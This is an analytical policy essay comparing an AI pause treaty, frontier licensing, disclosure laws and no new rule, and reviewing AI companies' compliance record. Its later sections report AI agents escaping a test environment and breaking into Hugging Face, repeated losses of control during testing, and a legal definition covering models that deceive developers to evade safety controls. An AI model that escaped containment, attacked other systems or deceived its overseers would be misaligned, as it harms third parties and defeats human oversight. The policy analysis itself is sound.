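The model also favors the other side, because its life expectancy of 1,400 years assumes that whoever controls a superintelligence will share its medicine with people.

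### Two mixed comparisons

The mixed comparison that most favors a pause is between a global halt that everyone obeys and the race as it is today. Scher and colleagues mostly avoid it, because they say outsiders or secret state projects might make their agreement fail. They come closer to it when they discuss authoritarian government. Under an agreement, they expect safeguards to limit the abuse of chip tracking and surveillance of researchers. They expect that without one, perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence, with very little public oversight. They assume that governments would restrain themselves under a treaty but fail to restrain companies without one, which could be true, but they would need to explain why.

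The opposite comparison is between a pause that governments evade and a careful, law-abiding race. Some opponents of a pause fear that the American and Chinese governments would run well-funded secret programmes despite a ban, and think this might be worse than having no ban. A fair comparison would have to include what the same two governments would do in an open race, with no treaty to restrain them and more reason to fear falling behind. They might well run secret programmes then too.

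Advocates reply that a ban still reduces an activity even if some people break it. There is probably less human cloning than there would be without a ban, and serious research is hard to do in secret. This is plausible for the total amount of work, but the projects that remain may be the most dangerous, because a powerful government can hide its work better than a small company can.

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI race has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe as developers and governments would actually conduct it, and a 15% chance if every developer obeyed existing law and kept its safety promises. Suppose also that a pause everyone obeyed would reduce the chance to 10% by giving researchers time to prepare.

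If the pause leaks, there is a 40% chance that a secret or outside project reaches superintelligence before the pause ends, and such a project has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Otherwise the chance is 10%, as before. The total risk of the leaky pause is

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%.

| Comparison | Pause | Race | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone obeys in both cases | 10% | 15% | Pause safer by 5 points |
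| Realistic behaviour in both cases | 26% | 30% | Pause safer by 4 points |
| Obeyed pause, realistic race | 10% | 30% | Pause safer by 20 points |
| Leaky pause, law-abiding race | 26% | 15% | Race safer by 11 points |

The pause does better in both matched comparisons, but only because of the numbers chosen. If a secret or outside project had more than a 50% chance of getting there first, the race would be safer than the pause under realistic behaviour. If a law-abiding race had less than a 10% chance of catastrophe, it would be safer than a pause that everyone obeyed.

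Opponents who rely on leaks also have to show that hidden projects are more dangerous than the open race. If a hidden project had the same 30% chance of causing a catastrophe as the race, the leaky pause would carry a risk of 18%, and it would remain safer than the race unless a hidden project was certain to get there first. Bostrom gives some reasons why military projects, at least, might be more dangerous. They might be less transparent, aim more at destructive uses and employ people who are worse at safety work. But a hidden project would probably be slower, which would give everyone else more time to find it or prepare.

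### Kennedy's case for the test ban

Kennedy had to make this kind of comparison in the summer of 1963, when American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), he told Americans that "secret violations are possible". The Soviet Union might explode a bomb far out in space without anyone noticing, or secretly prepare to leave the treaty and resume testing.

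He then argued that an illegal test would gain the Soviet Union little. The treaty allowed underground tests, so the Soviet Union could do most of what it wanted legally and more easily. If the United States discovered an illegal test, the treaty would end and the Soviet Union would face the consequences around the world.

Kennedy was just as realistic about the alternative. In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), he agreed that the United States would make further progress if it kept testing in the atmosphere, but said that the Soviet Union and other countries would too. He concluded that secret violations posed a much smaller risk than unlimited testing. He assumed the same Soviet Union in both cases, a rival that pursues its own advantage and will cheat if it gains by cheating. In his June speech, he had said more generally that no treaty could give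 absolute security against deception, but that a good one could still carry far fewer risks than the alternative.

The negotiators had also chosen terms to suit the compliance they could expect. Kennedy said the treaty prohibited "only those tests that we ourselves can police". He would have preferred to ban every test, but a ban on underground tests required on-site inspectors, which the Soviet Union would not accept. Both governments said they wanted to limit testing, but their disagreement over inspection restricted what the treaty could cover. This is also a difficulty for advocates who say that states with a common aim can settle the terms later.

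Some disagreed with Kennedy's conclusion. Time reported that Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, told the Senate that signing the treaty had been a mistake and that ratifying it would be an "enormously greater mistake". He objected mainly that the treaty would prevent the United States from perfecting a missile defence. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, also saw net military disadvantages, but was willing to accept the treaty because the negotiators had already initialled it.

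Teller's objection would have applied even if the Soviet Union had never cheated, because the United States, by keeping to the treaty, would have given up the tests he wanted. To answer him, Kennedy had to argue that underground tests would be enough to keep American forces strong, and that unlimited testing would leave both sides worse off. Showing that violations were unlikely or unimportant would not have answered the objection. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 16 to 1 in favour of the treaty.

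### Applying Kennedy's test to AI

An advocate of an AI pause can copy the form of Kennedy's argument, but would have trouble claiming, as he did, that cheats gain little. A state that secretly built a controllable superintelligence might gain more than it could from any illegal bomb test. Scher acknowledged in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that the rewards look larger than in earlier bans. He compared Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion with the market for CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, of about $10 billion when governments restricted them. A year's sales and a company's share value aren't directly comparable, but there is clearly more money at stake in AI.

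Scher replies that superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, would destroy the state that built it. If he is right and leaders believe him, they have nothing to gain by cheating. But if leaders think they could control it, they have a strong reason to cheat. An advocate who expects high compliance is therefore relying on leaders to share MIRI's view of the danger for decades.

Kennedy also had a safeguard that an AI pause would lack. He promised to keep American laboratories active and ready to resume testing, so the Soviet Union could not have gained much of a lead by cheating. In an AI pause, the same readiness could be dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if states keep their chips, one of them could break the agreement and build superintelligence before the others could stop it. Destroying the chips might extend the time needed to do this to a decade or more, but states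 would then lose the benefits of safe AI and be less willing to join. MIRI's draft lets states keep their chips and relies on inspectors.

Advocates of a pause still have a good argument when they assume realistic behaviour on both sides. Some states would stay out of a pause and some members might cheat, but states that can't buy chips and projects that have to hide would probably take longer to reach superintelligence than companies racing in the open. This supports the claim that a pause would delay superintelligence, but it doesn't show that a pause would make the world safe, because the project that eventually got there might be a bad one. Advocates who assume full obedience on both sides have to argue that a careful race would also end badly. MIRI argues this because it thinks even careful developers don't know how to control a superintelligence.

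Opponents of a pause can still argue that it would delay whatever good superintelligence would do and that governments might never end it, since neither argument depends on cheating. Their argument that some projects would continue despite a pause works only if they can show that those projects would be worse than the ones it stopped, and that governments would not run the same projects secretly in an open race.

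Copying Kennedy more closely would mean banning only what members can check. Bostrom mentions a small version of this, in which the United States and China temporarily suspend large training runs and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres are idle. Governments could probably expect better compliance with this than with MIRI's draft, because it leaves out the research ban, which is harder to check. But it would cover less. If researchers kept cutting the necessary computation to a third each year, after two years a run could match today's largest with a ninth of the computation, possibly in a data centre too small for the inspectors to visit.

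## Licensing, disclosure and no new rule compared on equal terms

Most proposals for governing frontier AI stop short of a pause. One of the most detailed was published in November 2026 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for a law to slow the leading companies down. The plan comes close to licensing, and much of the argument over it depends on whom each side expects to behave well.

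### Amodei's plan

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would bind only frontier companies. They would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model, started using one internally or released one, and they would have to report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside firms would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of human control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as an employee, as some bank supervisors do.

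A much more capable model could not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. An agency would also set capability levels that a company could not exceed without better safeguards, but the plan gives no figures for these levels.

If the regulator does nothing, a company that needs a licence has to wait, while a company subject only to a power to block can go ahead. A well-run regulator might get similar results from both. A regulator with too few staff would delay safe models under a licence and let dangerous ones through under a power to block, so anyone forecasting the plan's effects needs to know which version Congress would write.

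The strongest argument for either version of licensing is that it can stop a dangerous model before anyone is hurt. A published report can only warn people, and a lawsuit usually comes after the harm.

The case also assumes that companies would obey. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". A mandate ensures only that the rules cover every company. He argues that voluntary rules are not enough because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public, but so could a single company that broke the law. His argument compares promises that companies break with a law that they all keep. In a September essay quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he made the more careful claim that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to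 cooperate voluntarily". That is true, and it allows the government to punish them, but it does not make them willing to comply.

The 60- to 90-day wait would probably be the hardest part to enforce. Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called this delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose falling behind rivals costs a company $10 million for each day of the legal wait. The whole wait then costs $600 million to $900 million. If inspectors catch half the companies that cheat, the fine has to be $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion to make waiting worthwhile. The wait would cost less if every rival waited too, so a company's compliance partly depends on how much it expects its rivals to comply. A company could also cheat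 by describing ordinary research as safety work.

Other critics think the plan would fail even if everyone obeyed it, so more inspectors would not address their objection. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, thinks slowing development is not enough and that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

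David Sacks, who advises President Trump on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for companies turning a regulator or the rules to their own advantage. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. If compliance cost every developer $50 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue at a company with $5 billion in sales and half at one with $100 million.

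The plan leaves out small developers, which weakens Sacks's further objection that it would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. The FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, draws a similar line. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuse on X, the bill would require only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years to hire licensed assessors. Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise recommended aiming a frontier AI law at large developers instead of at particular models or uses.

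So the complaint doesn't apply to the plan as written, though it may apply later. Safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and alter, and they could press a regulator to lower the thresholds. Exempting small developers weakens the charge of regulatory capture, but it means the plan covers fewer developers.

Sacks's second objection is delay. In August he called a similar proposal a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that China would win while models waited for their tests, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). amuse on X imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage of inspectors has the same effect as a ban. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have anticipated this, because their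 bill would have Congress's auditors check the supply of assessors every year. Like Casar's objection, this one doesn't depend on anyone breaking the law, since the public would still wait nine months for a safe model if every company complied.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that a draft bill promoted by Anthropic leaked in October 2026, which gave critics new grounds to warn of regulatory capture. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture takes years and happens mostly in private, whereas the argument over AI rules is public and much of the public distrusts the industry. This is a good reason to doubt that companies will capture the law when Congress writes it, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will capture the agency ten years later, when fewer people are watching.

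The evaluators are open to doubt as well. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A contract that large would give Accenture a reason not to upset Anthropic.

### Motives on each side

Amodei warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei's essay spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. Freiman made a similar complaint about Rawls.

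The plan offers some protection against bad officials. States could pass stricter laws than Congress, and people could still sue companies that had followed the federal rules. If a captured agency approved a dangerous model, a state or a court might step in. But these safeguards only help when the agency is too lenient. A president's appointees might also block a model to punish a company they disliked. The FRONTIER Act would let companies challenge emergency restrictions, but it would limit courts' review of provisional orders.

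Sacks is more consistent about companies than he first appears. In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to slow down without waiting for permission. He thinks selfishness leads companies to lobby for rules that hurt their rivals but also makes them careful, because a serious cyberattack carried out with their products would expose them to enormous lawsuits.

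He is less even-handed about public institutions. He assumes that a licensing agency would be slow and easily captured, but that courts would work well enough to change how companies behave. A company that can capture a safety agency can also hire the best lawyers, drag out a lawsuit and ask Congress to limit its liability.

Officials would also be involved if Congress passed nothing. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. If officials are open to influence, private talks like these give companies at least as good a chance to influence them as a licensing procedure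 with published rules would.

### Four regimes and two tests

In an earlier study, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) tried to apply the same tests to disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Registration differs from disclosure in that the information goes to the government instead of the public. Guha and colleagues insist that anyone designing such rules must put compliance "front and center", and ask whether companies could comply at all and whether compliance would reduce the harm much.

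Their first test is technical feasibility, meaning whether engineers have agreed methods for doing what the rule requires. A law could order developers to put a hidden mark in all AI-written text, for example, but experts dispute whether anyone can do this reliably. The second is institutional feasibility, meaning whether the government could write the rule and run it. For each regime they then look for ways it might backfire. The table gives their main concerns:

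| Regime | Technical problem | Institutional problem | How it might backfire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Developers may be unable to collect or predict what the law asks for | Agencies need experts to choose the right information and check it | It burdens companies without helping anyone |
| Registration | The criteria may not track risk | High volume, evasion and overlapping agencies | It makes independent evaluation harder |
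| Licensing | One standard has to suit very different uses | Supervision and enforcement | It protects established companies |
| Auditing | Uniform, workable criteria are hard to find | Auditors may not stay independent | It works but costs a lot |

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the same research, warns that a licensing scheme might need a new agency and standards that would take months or years to set up, and that many of the worries about licensing also apply to the other three regimes. This comparison is fair because no regime looks better merely because it wasn't tested. Guha and colleagues favour modest steps, such as a system for reporting harmful incidents and public oversight of private auditors, and advise against a new AI superagency.

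Their tests don't treat every option equally. Having no new rule isn't one of the four regimes, so they don't examine existing law in the same way. They also sometimes prefer remedies from outside AI law. For example, they call disclosure a "meager substitute" for carbon taxes or cleaner power as a way to limit AI's environmental damage, but they don't ask there how well a carbon tax would work or how many firms would evade it.

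They also leave out political feasibility, meaning whether Congress would pass a rule. That treats all four alike in form, but they count it in disclosure's favour that it needs less agreement, because lawmakers who would never agree to ban police use of facial recognition might agree that police should say when they use it. This is at least partly a political advantage, which they meant to leave out of the comparison.

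The third gap concerns Estlund's distinction between being unable and being unwilling. Both tests deal mainly with whether companies and agencies *can* do what a rule requires, although evasion comes up under registration and independence comes up under auditing. Compliance with a feasible rule may still be poor. For example, a developer may be able to write an honest safety report but prefer not to.

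Guha and colleagues are careful about baselines in one case. They compared ChatGPT's pointers on making a pandemic virus with what a reader could find on Wikipedia, and judged the two substantially similar. They tested models from 2023, so their result is weak evidence about the models a law would cover now.

### The chain behind a disclosure law

Disclosure appeals to a government that doubts its own abilities, because officials only have to decide what companies should report. Companies collect the information, and nobody has to judge whether a model is safe.

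A report can prevent harm, however, only if the company tells the truth and somebody reads the report, understands it and can act on it. Guha and colleagues draw almost the same conditions from research on other disclosure laws, which work best when the information is verifiable, understandable and actionable.

Their example of the first condition failing is American food labeling. Regulators gave up random checks, and in 1994 the General Accounting Office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry. Governments have trouble even when they report on themselves. A 2020 presidential order told federal agencies, which had no competitors to worry about, to publish lists of the AI they used. At most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI published one, and Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its facial scanning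 as AI.

A truthful report may still be useless. Californians ignore warnings about carcinogens because they see so many. OpenAI has promised to publish a measure of how well its models predict text, which it regards as the nearest thing to an IQ score. But its chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate the measure differently, according to UA.News. Two companies could therefore both report honestly, and readers still couldn't tell whose model was more capable.

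The last condition is the hardest to meet for frontier AI. Fuel consumption figures help a buyer choose between two similar minivans. Investors can sell their shares when a company reports bad news, and may sue if it lied. But someone whose hospital shuts down after an AI-assisted cyberattack never chose the model, so even a clear report on it would not have helped them decide anything.

A company can comply with a disclosure law without reducing any risk. Suppose it publishes an accurate 200-page report on time. On page 140, it discloses that its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus and that it will release the model next week. The company has complied in full. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* makes the general point that no existing law requires a frontier developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

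A better case for disclosure is that having to publish something can change what a company does before it publishes. Guha and colleagues cite research on American hedge funds, which changed their internal governance when they had to report more about themselves. The benefits appeared even without regulators enforcing the rule, but the investors were sophisticated. A study of accounting rules found benefits mainly where enforcement had become stricter at the same time. The best case for disclosure therefore assumes either expert readers with power over the company or inspectors who check the reports, and paying for inspectors removes much of disclosure's cost advantage.

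High compliance may also mean that a law requires little. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state AI bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did had become law. Companies should find it easy to obey a rule that matches their existing practice, but the rule will add little to the baseline unless it stops them from abandoning that practice.

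A licence depends on a similar chain, but it appoints a reader and gives that reader the power to act. Suppose that under a disclosure law there is an 80% chance that a company reports a danger truthfully, a 50% chance that a competent person then notices it, and a 30% chance that this person can get something done. The chance that the report prevents the harm is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 12%.

Under a licence the company has more reason to lie, because telling the truth may get its model blocked, so suppose the first figure falls to 60%. If an official notices the danger 90% of the time and then blocks the model 70% of the time, the licence prevents the harm in about 38% of cases. But if officials are captured or timid and block the model less than about 22% of the time after noticing the danger, the disclosure law does better. With these invented numbers, the ranking depends on whether Amodei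 or Sacks is right about officials.

### What no new rule relies on

Leaving the law alone is a baseline that also needs a forecast. Companies, courts and customers already exist, but the analyst still has to predict how they will behave without a new rule.

Sacks makes the best case for no new rule. Companies know their own models better than any official, they face lawsuits if they are careless, and in his view the market already punishes models that act unpredictably. If they think a model is too dangerous, they can stop. This approach doesn't need a competent agency, but it does assume that the pressures on a company are roughly as large as the harm it could do.

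Liability comes closest to meeting that condition for medium-sized harms. A developer worth $100 billion could pay for a $5 billion cyberattack. But suppose its model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $1 billion. If claimants have an even chance of proving fault, that falls to $500 million. A $3 billion precaution that removed the danger would be well worth taking for society, but a selfish company would skip it.

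Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and thinks that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and calls liability a vital tool that isn't enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. Sacks objects in part to an approval process that "supersedes product liability". Amodei's plan doesn't have that fault, though it would be a serious one in a licence.

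Insurers might make liability work better, but they would have to tell careful developers from careless ones, charge the careless ones more, and perhaps inspect a company before covering it. This would be difficult for a catastrophe that has never happened. Insurers would probably also cap their payouts, which would leave the largest harms uninsured.

Customer pressure has a similar limit. Customers punish a company whose model deletes their files, but they have less reason to punish one whose model helps strangers attack somebody else. They also can't stop using a model that was never released to them. Sacks cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a reason reliability is now good business. According to The American Conservative, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model at the time. Customers could respond only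 after the incident became public, and only by judging the company's other products.

Investors may sometimes reward caution. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day it announced the delay. This is weak evidence, since other news could have moved the price that day.

Amodei puts more weight on recruitment. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. He says that once a few recruits do this, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this pressure a "race to the top" and believes people underestimate it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but thinks it could mislead Anthropic's rivals, because candidates who want to seem a good fit there may overstate how much they care about safety. He also thinks even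 Anthropic's standards are far too low, so a race to match them would not make the industry safe.

The remaining option is to rely on companies' promises. At the end of September 2026, the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Sacks told Amodei and Altman that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it, since the two of them are the frontier. Google has since released four frontier models in about a month, so two companies' promises may not be enough. OpenAI's own proposal, published a few hours after Amodei's, would limit how far AI could surpass humans and raise the limit as safety methods improved. UA.News notes that the proposal doesn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

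### Which promises belong in the baseline

The EPA's warning that firms sometimes act voluntarily to avoid regulation applies to these promises. It matters now in the United States because Democrats, who have called for AI legislation, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

Suppose voluntary measures now prevent 30 units of harm but would prevent only 10 if Congress permanently rejected a licence. A licence that would prevent 60 units in total therefore adds 50 to the baseline of 10. The gain would be only 30 if we took today's conduct as the baseline, and 60 if we assumed that companies do nothing without a law.

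The true split is hard to observe. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following his proposed law voluntarily, and according to Diario TI he presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments. Without a law, the company might keep them because it believes in them, or drop them if its rivals never follow. The baseline also includes some government involvement. A Hoover Institution paper describes a presidential order of June 2026 that set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators and barred interpreting the order as authority for mandatory licensing.

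### One selfish company under each option

A single example can show how the same company would act under each of the three options. The company has found a flaw in a new model, and fixing it would cause a delay costing $600 million. If it releases the model without the fix, it expects to lose $500 million through lawsuits and departing customers. With no new rule, it releases the model without the fix because that is the smaller loss.

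A disclosure law requires the company to report the flaw. If it does so honestly, customers and lawyers have advance warning, and the expected loss from releasing the model rises to $900 million. But if the company can hide the flaw with a 30% chance of being caught and fined $200 million, hiding it and releasing the model costs $560 million on average, which is less than the fix. Under a licence with the same inspectors and fine, the company hides the flaw from the licensing office for the same reason, so neither law gets the flaw reported or fixed.

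If both laws include a $1 billion fine and embedded evaluators who catch 90% of hidden flaws, hiding the flaw costs $1.4 billion on average. The last column shows what happens if the fix costs $1 billion instead of $600 million.

| Regime | Fix costs $600 million | Fix costs $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new rule | Releases the flawed model | Releases the flawed model |
| Disclosure or licence, weak enforcement | Hides the flaw and releases | Hides the flaw and releases |
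| Disclosure, strong enforcement | Fixes the flaw | Reports the flaw and releases |
| Licence, strong enforcement | Fixes the flaw | Fixes the flaw |
| Licence, strong enforcement, captured officials | Releases the flawed model | Releases the flawed model |

When a flaw is cheap to fix, the evaluators and the fine produce the entire benefit, and they produce as much of it under a disclosure law as under a licence. An advocate who compared a licence with evaluators to a disclosure law without them would credit the licence with the evaluators' effect. The power to refuse permission matters only when the company would rather admit the flaw and release the model than fix it.

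The last row assumes that applications are confidential and that officials approve the model despite knowing about the flaw. The company can then tell officials the truth and still expect to lose only $500 million, because the public never learns of the flaw. In the first column, that makes a captured licence worse than a well-enforced disclosure law. Publishing the applications would bring the expected loss back up to $900 million, and the company would fix the flaw that is cheaper to fix, even with captured officials.

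## How far AI companies have complied so far

The company in that example does whatever costs it least, but real developers may behave better or worse. Since 2023 they have made promises to governments, filed documents under new laws and, in one case, switched off their newest models on an official's order. Compliance figures range from under 5% to 100% across this record and an earlier law on hiring software. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as compliance.

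### Promises to governments

In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing models for dangers before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models can do. Sixteen companies had signed by 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company on how far its public conduct matched the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, with 13%. The six highest scorers, all with at least 60%, were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum.

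These scores are marks on a rubric, so 60% doesn't mean that a company kept six promises in ten. They also depend on what companies disclose. A company would lose points for not describing how it guarded its model weights, even if it guarded them well, and would gain points by exaggerating its precautions. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting their weights, but some of them may have had protections they didn't disclose. The White House had created no way to monitor the commitments, and many were too vague to tell what would satisfy them.

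An analyst who reuses a compliance figure should also use one for the companies the rule would cover. The average across all sixteen companies was only about half, but a frontier licence would apply mostly to companies in the top group.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four more made the same promise later. Each company would explain in its framework which risks it considered intolerable and how it would prevent them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below the level it considered intolerable. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, or 60% of the signatories.

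*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded those twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The companies had never promised to meet these criteria, so a low score doesn't mean a company broke a promise. But the scores do show that the 60% figure is a poor guide to what the frameworks contain.

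Some companies published safety documents late. Elon Musk's xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final framework and published one in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety document about three weeks later. Time reported that sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge, while Google said it was keeping its commitments. An annual count would record both companies as fully compliant, although people had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for weeks before they could read about its safety tests.

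In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic made a more demanding promise on its own, to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone while competitors went ahead.

Anthropic withdrew the promise instead of breaking it, like the students who gave up their virginity pledges. A researcher who counted only broken promises would therefore miss the loss of protection.

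Nine months later Anthropic delayed a major training run, though no promise required it to. UA.News reports that the delay applies to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next flagship model, and that smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. This shows that a leading company will sometimes slow down voluntarily. But the delay can't be scored as compliance, because Anthropic chose the terms and can change them.

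### Three disclosure laws

Some of these promises have since become law. The main statutes are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, New York's RAISE Act in its amended form, and the European Union's AI Act:

| | California | New York | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
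| Training threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework and report to a new state office | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model, give documents to regulators |
| Reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
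| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that California's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write a framework, follow it and review it every year. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill notes that these summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether companies comply with that duty.

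For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million, which is 600 times the Californian maximum for a single violation. Under the simple model of fines, companies should comply better with the European law than with the Californian one if the duties cost the same to obey and regulators are equally likely to catch a violation.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, mostly requires what companies were already doing. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Bloomberg Law that the companies it covers were "basically already doing these things" (*AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law*, 2025). Developers usually publish a "system card" with a new model, describing its abilities and the tests they ran. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a developer whose cards already contain the required information would count as complying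 with the duty to report on new models.

Large developers also write the frameworks they must follow. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A company that finds its framework inconvenient can therefore weaken it and remain in compliance, much as Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. A compliance rate under such a law measures each company's conduct against a standard it sets for itself, so companies with less ambitious frameworks can comply more easily.

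### California's first year

California's SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The public record on compliance so far consists largely of accusations.

Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI broke the law at least three times in 2026. In May OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, under which it would rate each new model from one to three for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Midas found no such ratings for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

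OpenAI denies breaking the law. It assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and says the May document explains how its practices fit the legal requirements. On this view, the ratings are not a separate requirement. The compliance rate for the three releases is therefore 0% if Midas has read the duty correctly and 100% if OpenAI has.

The one substantive gap between the two documents is that the older policy, according to Midas, has no separate assessment of loss of control. That risk became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. If Midas is right, OpenAI complied with the parts of the new framework that matched what it already did, but fell short on what the framework added.

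On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack over two and a half days. Its two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, legal categories much older than SB 53. The state is seeking court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 for each violation. No court has ruled on the claims. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson says that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

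SB 53 may not have covered the attack. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that a catastrophic risk involves at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An intrusion into another company's servers might meet none of these conditions, so a company could comply fully with the current reporting duty without telling the state about the next such attack. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to require monitoring for such incidents during training and evaluation.

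The lawsuit also shows that a company's record of incidents depends on how carefully it looks for them. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Another developer might have none on record because its agents were safer or because it kept worse logs. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions, so even OpenAI's figure may be too low. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and shared information.

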